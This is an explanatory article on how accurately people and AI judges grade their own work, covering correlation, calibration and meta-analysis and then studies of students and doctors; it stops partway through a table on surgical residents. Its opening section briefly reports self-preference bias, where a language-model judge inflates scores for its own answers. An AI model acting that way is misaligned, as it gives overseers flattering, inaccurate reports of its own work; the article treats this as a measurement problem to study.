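# How accurate self-grading is, in people and in AI judges

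## What does it mean for a self-grade to be accurate?

A self-grade is a score, rank or pass/fail verdict that a person or an AI model gives their own work. For example, a student finishes an essay and gives it 75 out of 100. Or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a medical question, and a developer then gives the question and answer back to the same model and asks it for a score from 1 to 10. To find out whether a self-grade is accurate, someone has to compare it with an outside standard, such as a teacher's mark, a test result or a verified answer.

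A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token given the text so far, and the program picks one. The model produces a score the same way, so grading needs no separate machinery. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score or compare answers. The definition in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes answers from other models and from the judge itself.

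*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares the three main formats in which such judges work. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it reads one answer and gives it a numerical score. In rubric-based evaluation, it marks each criterion on an explicit list ("the answer contains no commas") as met or unmet. The format limits what we can learn about the judge's accuracy. A pairwise verdict only ranks the two answers, so we can't use it to detect that a judge scores everything ten points too high. With a rubric, a few lines of code can check whether the judge was right to mark "no commas" as met.

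### Order and level

Suppose a teacher marks five essays, and the five students who wrote them each mark their own. The table shows the teacher's marks and two sets of self-grades from two imaginary classes.

| Essay | Teacher | Self-grades, class A | Self-grades, class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 85 | 50 |
| Mean | 70 | 75 | 70 |

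Rank agreement is the extent to which self-grades put people or pieces of work in the same order as the outside standard. Researchers usually report it as a correlation. With $s_i$ for the self-grade of essay $i$, $t_i$ for the teacher's mark, and bars for means, the common (Pearson) correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

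The correlation $r$ measures how closely the points fit a straight line. It runs from −1 (the points lie on a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the points lie on a rising line). For class A, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal 500, so $r = 1$. For class B, $r = -1$. A variant named after Charles Spearman, which first replaces every mark with its rank, gives the same values here.

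Average bias is the mean self-grade minus the mean outside grade, $\bar{s} - \bar{t}$, so a positive value means overrating. Class A has a bias of +5. Class B has a bias of zero, although its weakest writer claims a 90 and its best writer claims a 50.

Self-grades can correlate perfectly with quality and still be too high, or be right on average and still rank the essays badly. Class A's self-grades are also 15 points too high for the weakest essay and 5 points too low for the strongest, because they span only 20 points while the essays' quality spans 40. Neither the correlation nor the average shows this. The average size of the error, regardless of sign, is 7 points for Class A and 24 for Class B, which at least reflects Class A's greater accuracy.

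Which number matters depends on how the grades are used. A teacher who wants to know which students need help can use class A's self-grades uncorrected, because they put the students in the right order. A university that fails everyone below 60 cannot use them that way, because the student who earned a 50 reported a 65 and would pass.

Researchers have mostly used correlation to measure accuracy. Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002), in *Measuring Self-assessment*, sorted the quantitative studies of self-assessment in higher education and the health professions by method. Of the 62 that analysed whole groups, 41 correlated self-grades with an outside measure, 27 compared the averages of the two, and 16 counted how often they matched. Some studies used more than one method.

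### Confidence in single answers

Often the work being graded is a single answer that is either right or wrong, and the self-grade is a stated probability that it is right. Two further properties then matter.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a grader is calibrated, for example, 80% of the answers it marks with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who estimates that 10% of her first diagnoses are wrong, and who is wrong 10% of the time. The paper also points out that much medical research cannot measure calibration because it collected answers like "somewhat confident", which don't correspond to a specific success rate.

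The usual statistic is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share correct and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is ideal, but it is easy to reach without any insight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that reports 0.7 confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its reports still don't show which answers to distrust.

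That model lacks discrimination, which is how well a grader's scores separate correct work from incorrect work. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one had the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In symbols, AUROC is $\Pr(\text{score}(x^+) > \text{score}(x^-))$, where $x^+$ is a correct answer, $x^-$ is an incorrect one, and ties count as half a win.

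A model can score well on calibration error and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose seven of ten answers are correct. A model that gives all ten a confidence of 0.7 has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A second model gives the seven correct answers 0.9 and the three wrong ones 0.6. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, because none of the answers it rated 0.6 were correct. The second model is more useful for deciding which answers to recheck, while the first is better for someone who takes the stated confidence at face value.

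The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.115. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense value the Brier score because a model can minimise it only by giving honest probabilities, whereas it can bring its calibration error close to zero by always stating its overall success rate.

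Psychologists draw the same distinction under other names (discrimination appears as "resolution" or "sensitivity"), and they have found problems in measuring it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn against simply correlating each person's confidence with their correctness. A shy person who rates nearly every answer "low confidence" will get a poor correlation even if she privately knows which answers are right. In theory, AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. But it varies with the difficulty of the task, which matters when comparing strong and weak performers. When someone is purely guessing on a two-choice task, they get some answers right by chance, and no amount of insight could tell them which. A low AUROC on very hard questions may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than poor insight.

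An AI judge that overrates its own answers may simply be lenient with every model's answers. Pombal and colleagues therefore count inflated self-grades as bias only when the judge inflates grades for its own output more than for unrelated models' output. That comparison requires separate measures.

### Pooling many studies

Studies of self-grading are often small, and their scales differ. To combine them, reviewers first convert each result into an effect size, which expresses the size of a difference or relation in units that studies can share. A correlation is already an effect size. For average bias, they usually use a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the means divided by a standard deviation. In Class A, the gap was 5 points and the standard deviation of the teacher's marks was about 15.8, so the standardised mean difference is 0.32.

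A meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. Most methods amount to a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_i Y_i W_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is the effect size in study $i$ and $W_i$ its weight, commonly one over the squared standard error, so that larger and more precise studies count for more. If one study finds a bias of 2 points and another, with three times the weight, finds 10, the pooled figure is 8.

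Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical evidence, that meta-analyses can "mislead seriously" when reviewers neglect flaws within studies or variation between them. In studies of self-grading, a pooled bias near zero could mean that most groups grade themselves fairly, or that half overrate themselves and half underrate themselves. If every study has the same measurement flaw, pooling forty of them gives a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

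### What is wrong with the usual measurements

Ward and colleagues argue that faults of this kind occur throughout the literature and undermine its standard conclusion that people are poor judges of their own work.

They begin with the outside standard, which is usually an expert's opinion. Experts disagree. In one study of orthopaedic residents, whom supervisors rated from memory after a long rotation, the agreement between supervisors (inter-rater reliability, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.27. Two communication experts watching videotapes of a short patient interview reached 0.94. No self-grade can track an expert better than the expert's own consistency allows, and a standard formula adjusts for this:

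$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of the experts}}}$$

By the same formula, even residents who judged their own work perfectly could expect their self-assessments to correlate at only about 0.52 with those of one of the orthopaedic supervisors. In a study of interviewing skills by Regehr and others, the correction raised the correlation between students' and experts' assessments from 0.43 to 0.58.

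Experts and self-graders may also be judging different qualities. Ward and colleagues cite evidence that clinical supervisors weight knowledge heavily, while medical students give more weight to other qualities, such as how they deal with patients. A low correlation between their grades would then reflect disagreement about what good work is. In *The Future of Student Self-Assessment*, Panadero, Brown and Strijbos (2015) acknowledge that one can dispute whether any objective standard exists. They rely instead on social agreement, since people in education accept test scores and competent judges as the standard. They add that a self-grade matching the teacher's total proves little, because a teacher can give two students the same grade for quite different reasons.

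Self-grades can also seem inaccurate because people use the scale differently. Ward and colleagues imagine four students whom an expert gives 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 7, and who all give themselves a 5. Because the self-grades do not vary, their correlation with the expert's grades is zero (strictly, undefined), and the students seem unable to judge their own work. But if the students also grade one another, the best student might give her classmates 4, 3 and 2, so her own 5 puts her first. The weakest might give the others 6.5, 6 and 5.5, so his 5 puts him last. In this example, all four know the exact order but differ in what they take a 5 to mean.

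The last objection is that a correlation describes a whole class with a single number, which a minority can sharply lower. In another invented case, 100 of 120 people grade themselves perfectly, ten strong performers badly underrate themselves and ten weak ones badly overrate themselves. The correlation for the whole group is 0.236. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that people in general lack insight, even though five in six grade themselves perfectly. Averages can be just as misleading, as class B showed.

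Studies often find that weak performers overrate themselves and strong performers underrate themselves. This pattern can appear without any vanity or modesty. Whenever the correlation between two measures is less than 1, extreme scores on one tend to go with less extreme scores on the other, which is called regression to the mean. If the five students had drawn their self-grades at random around an average of 70, the writer of the 50-point essay would overrate himself by 20 points on average, and the writer of the 90-point essay would underrate herself by the same amount.

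These objections explain some of the poor results on self-grading, but probably far from all of them. The invented cases prove that a low correlation can coexist with good insight, but not how often it does. Correcting for unreliable experts brought a real correlation to 0.58, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. Ward and colleagues themselves also list several studies in which people graded their peers more accurately than themselves. Peer grades are compared with the same fallible experts' grades and made on scales that people use just as differently, so measurement problems alone can't easily explain the gap.

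They propose that researchers stop comparing people with each other. In a study they describe, Fitzgerald and colleagues had medical students estimate their scores at each of ten stations of a practical examination, then computed each student's correlation between estimated and actual scores across the ten. This correlation reflects whether a student knows her strong stations from her weak ones, even if her idea of a 5 is peculiar to her. It doesn't measure whether she is competent overall. It also can't be computed for a student who gives himself 3 out of 5 at every station, even if he is right every time.

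### Finished work, general ability and the next step

A self-grade here means a verdict on finished work, such as an essay, rather than on general ability. Researchers have often called both self-assessment. *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment* (Andrade, 2019) sorts the field by whether people are judging their competence, their way of working or their product, and leaves out sweeping verdicts such as "I am good at math". Andrade's concern is usefulness for learning, but the distinction also matters for measurement. A second person can mark the same essay, whereas general ability offers no single piece of work to mark, and people judging their own must summarise years of half-remembered performances. Many studies of doctors asked about ability, which is one reason to keep their correlations separate from those for essays and examinations.

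Panadero and colleagues count looking back on finished work as self-assessment, but not predicting how one will do on a future test.

Most everyday self-judgment consists of deciding whether to answer now, look something up, or pass the case to someone else. Andrade cites Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who suspect that people open a dictionary because they are unsure of a word, and seldom because they have concluded that their vocabulary is poor. People seem fairly good at these decisions. In experiments by Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith that Fraundorf and colleagues review, participants answered general-knowledge questions and lost money for each error, but could decline to answer without penalty. When they later had to answer every question, they did much worse on the ones they had first declined, so they had known, at least roughly, which questions they couldn't answer. McConnell, Regehr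 and colleagues (2012) found similar question-by-question monitoring among candidates in a medical qualifying examination, with stronger evidence of it in high performers than in low ones.

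## How accurately do students grade their own work?

To grade a whole essay, a student has to weigh the good parts against the bad and turn the result into a number that means the same to her as to her teacher. At least three meta-analyses have pooled studies that compare students' judgments with an outside standard.

### The overall estimates

*Student self-assessment in higher education* (Falchikov and Boud, 1989) pooled studies that compared students' marks for their own work with their teachers' marks. The marks agreed more closely in advanced courses than in introductory ones, and in science than in other fields. They also agreed more closely in well-designed studies than in poorly designed ones, so some of the inaccuracy in early studies probably came from the researchers' methods rather than the students.

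MARIO Education's *Self-Assessment*, a summary of later research for teachers, reports that students' and teachers' marks matched 64.1% of the time on average in this first meta-analysis. A match rate depends heavily on the grading scale. If half of a class earns a B and the other half a C, students who pick between the two grades by coin toss will match the teacher half the time. A match rate also doesn't measure whether students and teachers rank the work in the same order, or whether students grade themselves too high or too low on average.

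*A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* (Li and Zhang, 2021) combined 67 studies of language learners, with 97 independent samples and more than 68,500 participants. It found an overall correlation of .466 between self-assessments and external measures of language performance. This correlation shows how closely learners' self-ratings matched their relative performance, but not whether they overrated themselves. Much of the self-assessment used questionnaires with rating scales, so the correlation probably reflects how well learners judge their general ability at least as much as how well they grade a finished piece of work.

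If unreliable outside measures keep correlations low, as Ward and colleagues' criticism of the field implies, then studies with more reliable measures should find higher correlations. Li and Zhang also tested this prediction and found no significant effect, although the reliability of the self-assessment questionnaire did matter, as did training and the criteria learners used. Perhaps most of the language tests were reliable, so their reliability varied too little to reveal an effect. Still, the result makes it less likely that unreliable tests are the main reason the correlation is no higher than .466.

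The most relevant estimate for graded work comes from León, Panadero and García-Martínez (2023), in *How Accurate Are Our Students?*. They reviewed 160 articles with data from 29,352 participants, and their outside standard was an expert's score, usually the teacher's. They report both kinds of accuracy. For average bias, they found a standardised mean difference of $g = 0.206$, which means that students overrated themselves by about a fifth of a standard deviation. For rank agreement, they found $z = 0.472$. Here $z$ is a correlation after a transformation that makes correlations easier to average:

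$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Reversing the transformation gives $r \approx 0.44$, close to the figure for language learners.

León and colleagues warn that results varied widely between studies and that many articles left out crucial details of method. The two averages are therefore a poor guide to how accurately a particular class will grade its own work. For instance, students who received feedback or knew the subject well overrated their work less.

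### What the estimates mean for a class of thirty

Suppose a class of thirty has self-grades and teacher's marks that both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.44. In about 280 of the 435 possible pairs of students, the student with the higher self-grade also has the higher mark from the teacher. Random self-grades would match the teacher's order in about 218 pairs. If the teacher offers extra help to the ten students with the lowest self-grades, about five of them will be among the ten with the lowest marks from the teacher, compared with three or four if the teacher chose ten students at random.

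The average bias seems small by comparison. If the teacher's marks have a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, a $g$ of 0.206 means the average self-grade is about 2 points too high. A student in the middle of the class who overrates herself by that much gives herself a mark that would move her up two or three places.

But 2 points is what remains after the overestimates and underestimates have largely cancelled out. The spread of the individual errors depends on the correlation. If $s_s$ is the standard deviation of the self-grades and $s_t$ that of the teacher's marks, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

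$$s_d = \sqrt{s_s^2 + s_t^2 - 2\,r\,s_s s_t}$$

With both standard deviations at 10 and $r$ at 0.44, the standard deviation of the students' errors is 10.6 points. About seventeen of the thirty students would overrate themselves, about seven of them by more than 10 points. The other thirteen or so would underrate themselves, about four of them by more than 10 points. The average error, ignoring its direction, would be 8.6 points, four times the average bias.

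*Variability In The Accuracy Of Self-Assessments* (León, Vallejo and Nelson, 2021) reports the same thing in a real class of 63 third-year students at the University of Jaén in Spain. During the course, the students had practised grading work with a rubric, as their teacher would. At the end of a written exam marked out of 10, they wrote down the grade they expected. The teacher then marked the papers without seeing the names or the self-grades.

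The self-grades averaged 6.75 and the teacher's marks 6.62, an average bias of only 0.13 points. The correlation was .66, well above the pooled figure. But the class averages alone are not enough to judge whether these students could grade their own exams, because a third of them missed the teacher's mark by more than a point. The eight students who failed, with marks below 5, had given themselves a comfortable pass of 6.03 on average, and only one came within a point of the teacher's mark.

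### Self-marking in schools

Most of the research concerns universities, but Brown and Harris (2013), in *Student Self-Assessment*, reviewed 84 studies of school pupils. Drawing on that review, Brown, Andrade and Chen (2015), in *Accuracy in student self-assessment*, put the correlations between pupils' self-ratings and other measures at roughly .20 to .80, with few above .60. The studies they describe vary widely even when the outside standard is always a teacher's judgment:

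| Work that pupils judged | Pupils | Correlation with teacher | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science tests, with a rubric the pupils helped create | United States, grade 7 | .98 | Positive |
| Recorder playing | Taiwan, grade 7 | .41 | Not given |
| Group web-page projects | Taiwan, grade 8 | .52 | Not given |
| Drawings | Israel, kindergarten | .32 | +1.18 standard deviations |
| Drawings | Israel, grade 5 | .70 | −0.07 standard deviations |

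The science tests come from an experiment that Sadler and Good published in 2006. The pupils put the papers in almost exactly the teacher's order, with a correlation of .98. But the 24 pupils who graded themselves gave themselves higher marks on average than the teacher did, much like class A in the earlier example.

Marking a test against a rubric is partly clerical, because pupils have the answers on paper and can check them against the criteria one by one, so .98 is not evidence of exceptional insight. Pupils who estimate their scores without marking anything are much less accurate. Among 311 American children in grades 4 to 6 who judged their performance straight after each of five standardised tests, the average correlation with their actual scores was .27. In a study of 300 high school students in rural America, it was .48.

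The Israeli drawings suggest that young children heavily overrate their work and then grow out of it. Brown and colleagues cite several other studies in which older pupils judged themselves more accurately. León and colleagues, however, found less overrating in primary and secondary schools than in universities. The two results are compatible, because comparing school and university studies doesn't follow the same people as they age. The tasks may also differ, for example a spelling test at school and a dissertation at university.

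### What students say they base their grades on

Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment*, interviewed students about how they arrived at their own scores, because the gap between a student's score and an instructor's doesn't show this. In Madrid, 112 psychology students attended a seminar on academic writing and wrote an essay. A few days later, each student reread the essay, assessed it while thinking aloud, and gave it a score from 0 to 10 without a rubric. The students then received a rubric, an instructor's comments or both, and assessed the essay again. Finally, they learned the instructor's score and explained why it differed from their own first score.

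The correlation between the students' scores and the instructor's was only .246. The students' scores averaged 6.67 and the instructor's 7.01, so the students underrated themselves by about a third of a point on average. Pinedo and colleagues call this gap statistically significant, but their test result ($t = -1.918$ with 111 degrees of freedom) falls just short of the usual threshold for a two-sided test. Individual errors were much larger than the average suggests, with a standard deviation of 1.90 points. Forty students scored themselves about 1.5 points or more below the instructor, 24 scored themselves at least that far above, and only 48 came closer.

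Students could name several reasons, and the researchers sorted them into categories. The table shows how many students gave each of the main ones.

| Reason | All (112) | Underrated (40) | Close (48) | Overrated (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic view of their own work | 44 | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Same criteria and errors, different score | 37 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Noticed different errors | 29 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
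| Used different criteria | 23 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Instructor had other essays or resources to compare with | 13 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lacked the knowledge to judge | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Optimistic view of their own work | 11 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Many students who underrated themselves said they were being deliberately cautious. One said she would rather have the teacher's score come out higher than hers, because people who praise themselves are in for unpleasant surprises. Her score may therefore have been lower than her real opinion of the essay.

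Other students really did disagree with the instructor. One gave himself a 7 and still thought the instructor's 9 was too generous, because his text was poorly connected and some of its sentences were badly built. If he was right about the sentences, he and the instructor disagreed about what a 9 requires. His score counts as an error only because the study takes the instructor's score as the standard. Brown and colleagues make a related point about average bias, citing evidence that lenient teachers distort estimates of their students' accuracy. When a teacher marks generously, students who grade themselves fairly will seem too modest.

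Students who overrated themselves gave more varied explanations. Eight of the 24 mentioned confidence or high self-esteem, but nine said they had noticed different errors than the instructor did, and seven said they had used different criteria. One had looked mainly at the structure of her essay and paid little attention to whether the content fitted. Another, who gave herself three points too many, had based her grade on her previous experiences. Brown and Harris add that school pupils count their effort, which teachers can't see in the finished work and usually have no reason to reward.

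The students gave all of these explanations after learning the instructor's score, so the explanations are weak evidence about causes. A student who gave herself a 7 and then learned that the instructor gave her a 9 can easily conclude that she is hard on herself, but she might have blamed overconfidence if the instructor had given her a 5. Of the 38 students who received only the rubric, 22 blamed pessimism, compared with 10 of the 36 who received only the instructor's comments, even though all of them had chosen their scores before receiving either. The feedback may have changed how students explained their scores, or the rubric group may by chance have included more students who underrated themselves.

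### What happens when the self-grade counts

The students in Madrid had nothing to gain from grading themselves highly. If a self-grade counts toward the final mark, students might take the task more seriously and become more accurate, or they might give themselves a higher grade than they think they deserve.

Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues (2012), in *Summative self-assessment in higher education*, expected the first. They compared two groups of first-year trainee teachers at the University of Cádiz in Spain. The same professor taught both groups with the same methods, but in different courses. At the end of term, students wrote the final mark they thought they should receive, from 0 to 10. In one course, with 60 students, this self-grade made up 5% of the final mark, so claiming a 10 added half a point and claiming a 0 added nothing. In the other, with 62 students, it had no effect.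 The professor marked the exams and coursework before looking at the self-grades, and the researchers removed the 5% from the final marks before comparing them with the self-grades.

| | Self-grade counted | Self-grade did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean self-grade | 7.72 | 6.89 |
| Mean mark from professor | 7.44 | 6.78 |
| Average bias | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.29 | 1.13 |
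| Largest overestimate | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Largest underestimate | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Correlation with professor's marks | .10 | .33 |

Self-grades that counted were less accurate, contrary to what Tejeiro and colleagues had expected. They had almost no relation to the professor's marks, and the largest overestimates and underestimates were both larger. After the course, the professor interviewed the ten students with the largest gaps, all of whom came from the group whose self-grades counted. Some who had overrated themselves said they wanted the highest possible mark. Some who had underrated themselves did not want to seem selfish, or had found it stressful to grade themselves. An incentive to inflate self-grades can therefore also lead some students to lower theirs, if they worry about how a high grade will look.

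Tejeiro and colleagues conclude that self-grades should not count, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. The average self-grade did not differ significantly from the average mark in either group. The standard deviations of the gap between self-grade and mark, 1.29 and 1.13, are also much closer together than the extreme cases. The difference between the two correlations could easily be chance too. If the true correlations were equal, a standard test shows that groups of this size would still differ by at least that much about 19% of the time. The two groups also took different courses, so the subject may explain some of any remaining difference.

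The timing is also a problem, because the students filled in the questionnaire just before the theory exam, which made up 60% of the mark. Much of what they wrote down was therefore a prediction rather than a grade for finished work. This may help explain why even the group with nothing at stake reached a correlation of only .33, while the students in Jaén, who graded an exam they had just completed, reached .66.

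The experiment does show that most students did not take full advantage of the scheme. Everyone whose self-grade counted could have claimed a 10, but the average claim was 7.72. On average, they gave up only about a tenth of a point on their final mark, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave if the self-grade were worth 30% or decided who received a scholarship.

The 2023 meta-analysis by León and colleagues found less overrating when the assessment did not have a formative purpose, meaning that it was not meant to help students improve. This doesn't show that students become more honest when their self-grades count, because an assessment can lack a formative purpose without affecting anyone's marks. In the Jaén study, for instance, the students wrote a number on an exam paper for the research. The finding also comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

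Brown and colleagues recommend keeping self-grades out of course marks, and Brown and Harris describe a minority who want to include them so that students feel their judgments are valued. Direct comparisons like the one in Cádiz offer only modest support for the majority's advice. The better argument for it is that counting self-grades rewards students for inflating them. Under the Cádiz rule, each extra point a student claims adds 0.05 to her final mark, whatever the quality of her work. An honest student who deserves a 6 therefore gets a lower final mark than a classmate who deserves a 6 but claims a 9.

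A teacher could instead reward students for grading themselves close to the outside standard, which would penalize overrating and underrating equally. Brown and colleagues describe a study by Miller and Geraci in which 81 undergraduates predicted their scores on four exams. Among low performers, extra credit and concrete feedback were associated with more accurate predictions but not with higher exam scores. Other experiments with incentives have had mixed results, and Brown and colleagues advise using incentives with caution.

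## How accurately do clinicians judge their own competence?

Doctors often don't find out about their mistakes, whereas a student who misjudges an essay usually does when the teacher returns it. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die, and that the doctor may learn nothing from any of these outcomes.

The medical profession relies on doctors to notice the gaps in their own knowledge. In the United States, most state medical boards require doctors to earn continuing medical education credits, and doctors choose many of the courses themselves. A doctor who wrongly believes she is up to date on thyroid disease will probably take courses on something else.

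Early research was discouraging. Ward and colleagues summarise Gordon's 1991 review of 18 studies in the health professions. When people rated their factual knowledge, the correlations with outside measures ranged from .02 to .65. In the six studies that asked for a global rating of performance over a long period, the highest correlation was .32. The pooled correlation for students grading their own work was about .44.

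Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect standard here too. In one study that Ward and colleagues cite, supervisors rated the knowledge of surgical residents, who are doctors training to be surgeons. The ratings had a correlation of only .55 with the residents' scores on a national examination.

### The 2006 review of practising doctors

In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) looked for every study that could show how accurately doctors judge their own competence once they are qualified. They searched a specialist collection on continuing medical education and four large databases of medical, nursing and psychological research (MEDLINE, EMBASE, CINAHL and PsycINFO) going back as far as 1966.

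The reviewers included only studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure that other researchers could repeat. At least half of the participants had to be practising doctors, residents or similar professionals, such as nurse practitioners. Studies had to come from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand, which have similar training requirements. The reviewers excluded studies of medical students. If a study involved teaching, they used only results from before the teaching began.

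Of 725 articles, 17 qualified for the review. Three of them used two outside measures each, for a total of 20 comparisons across the 17 studies. The reviewers found little, no, or an inverse relation between self-ratings and the outside measure in 13 comparisons, and a positive relation in the other seven. They did not combine the results in a meta-analysis because the studies measured different skills in different ways.

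The table shows six of the studies and how the reviewers counted them.

| Participants | What they rated | Outside standard | Result | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Confidence in injecting a knee | Observed injection of a model knee | r = −.25 | Inverse |
| 67 New Zealand general practitioners | Knowledge of medical topics | True-false tests | r = .19 to .21 | Little or none |
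| 311 US family medicine residents | Expected examination score | Actual score | r no higher than .3 | Little or none |
| 41 US family medicine residents | Skill in the psychological side of care | Ratings by teaching staff | r = .29 to .50 | Positive |
| 178 US primary care and emergency doctors | Comfort with diagnosing smallpox | Written cases and photographs | Higher comfort went with better diagnosis | Positive |
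| 55 Canadian primary care doctors | Sensitivity to patients' hidden emotions | Patients' depression scores and medical charts | Higher self-raters were less accurate | Positive |

In the knee study, participants rated their confidence on a 10-point scale and injected a simulated knee, while observers scored them against precise criteria. The more confident participants did slightly worse. A course on the procedure brought confidence and skill somewhat closer together, but participants remained overconfident.

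The last row of the table looks like a mistake. Davis and colleagues counted this study as positive, but they report that doctors who thought themselves good at detecting hidden emotions were significantly less accurate than their colleagues. Moving the study to the other side would make the count 14 to 6.

Other entries depend on the cutoff chosen. Correlations of .29 to .50 counted as positive, while correlations of up to .3 in a much larger study counted as little or no relation. Some studies were also too small to be conclusive. With 67 general practitioners, an observed correlation of .20 is compatible with a true correlation between about −.04 and .42, and the top of that range is close to the pooled figure for students. The count of 13 to 7 is therefore only a rough guide, and the correlations themselves are more informative. The highest that Davis and colleagues report from any of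 the 17 studies is .50.

The result can also depend on the outside standard used to check the self-ratings. In one study, 22 newly qualified British doctors rated themselves on 15 common clinical skills. Their ratings agreed well with their supervisors' ratings but had no significant correlation with the scores trained observers gave them in a practical examination. The supervisors may have known the doctors' work better than an examiner could. They may also have mistaken confidence for skill, in which case their agreement with the doctors is weak evidence that the self-ratings were accurate. In most of the 17 studies, nothing prevented the outside assessors from seeing the self-ratings, which could have made the two sets of ratings more alike.

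Davis and colleagues conclude that doctors have a limited ability to assess themselves, and that the least skilled and the most confident were the least accurate. The family medicine residents with the lowest examination scores were worse than the others at recognising what they needed to learn. The newly qualified British doctors judged themselves less accurately on the skills they performed badly. Inaccurate self-assessment was about as common in studies of experienced doctors as in studies of trainees, so years of practice don't seem to correct it.

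### Can doctors choose their own courses?

Only two of the 17 studies asked doctors to identify what they needed to learn, which is the judgment that continuing education relies on. One was the New Zealand study in the table, and the other followed 17 British general practitioners with extra training in caring for dying children. The doctors rated their confidence and their learning needs in 19 areas, and kept diaries of situations in which they lacked knowledge or skill. Researchers used the diaries to work out what the doctors most needed to learn.

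The doctors recognised their gaps in biomedical knowledge, but they missed eight of the 11 most important needs. These concerned ethics, communication, teamwork and ways of coping. The study included only 17 doctors and no statistical tests, so it can't show how often doctors miss such needs. It suggests that doctors may notice a gap in their knowledge more easily than a poor conversation, perhaps because they can look up facts.

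Most of the other studies compared doctors with one another. But to choose between a course on diabetes and one on thyroid disease, a doctor only has to know which of the two diseases she understands less well.

Even if doctors know their relative weaknesses, they may not learn more by choosing their own topics. Fraundorf and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, people who choose what to study learn more than people who divide their time equally among topics. But a meta-analysis of classroom studies found little or no benefit from choosing. Nobody yet knows whether doctors choose topics better than an algorithm that uses their past test results.

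### Ratings by colleagues

Tests capture only part of a doctor's work, so some researchers have used colleagues' opinions as the outside standard. *Self and peer assessment of pediatricians, psychiatrists and medicine specialists* (2006) compared how 304 practising specialists rated their own work with how about eight colleagues rated each of them on the same 38-item questionnaire. Doctors ranked in the bottom quarter by their colleagues tended to rate themselves 30 to 40 percentile ranks higher than their colleagues did, while those in the top quarter rated themselves 30 to 40 ranks lower.

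These gaps are about as large as they would be if the doctors had ranked themselves at random. Doctors in the bottom quarter have an average percentile rank of 12.5. If their self-ratings were unrelated to their colleagues' ratings, their average rank by self-rating would be 50, which is 37.5 points too high. The top quarter would likewise come out 37.5 points too low. The study is therefore good evidence that the doctors and their colleagues hardly agreed on who was better. It is not evidence that weak doctors know themselves less well than strong ones, because the errors were about equally large at both ends.

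Lipsett, Harris and Downing (2011), in *Resident Self-Other Assessor Agreement*, found more agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings in a study of 62 surgical residents at Johns Hopkins University. Every three months for a year, the residents rated themselves overall and on nine competencies, including medical knowledge, clinical judgment, compassion and teamwork. Other residents, nurses and attending physicians (the senior doctors who supervise residents) rated them in the same way. On the scale of 1 to 5, a 3 meant the performance expected of a typical resident at that stage of training.

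For single competencies, correlations between residents' self-ratings and other people's ratings of them ranged from about .25 to .49. The averages depended heavily on who was rating and how good the resident was. In the table, a positive number means residents rated themselves higher than others rated them.

| Outside raters | Lowest quarter: nine competencies added up | Lowest quarter: overall rating | Highest quarter: nine competencies added up | Highest quarter: overall rating |
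|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | +0.39 | +1.20 | −2.04 | +0.34 |
| Other residents | +0.96 | +1.22 | −2.57 | +0.36 |
| Nurses | +5.14 | +1.51 | −2.35 | +0.21 |

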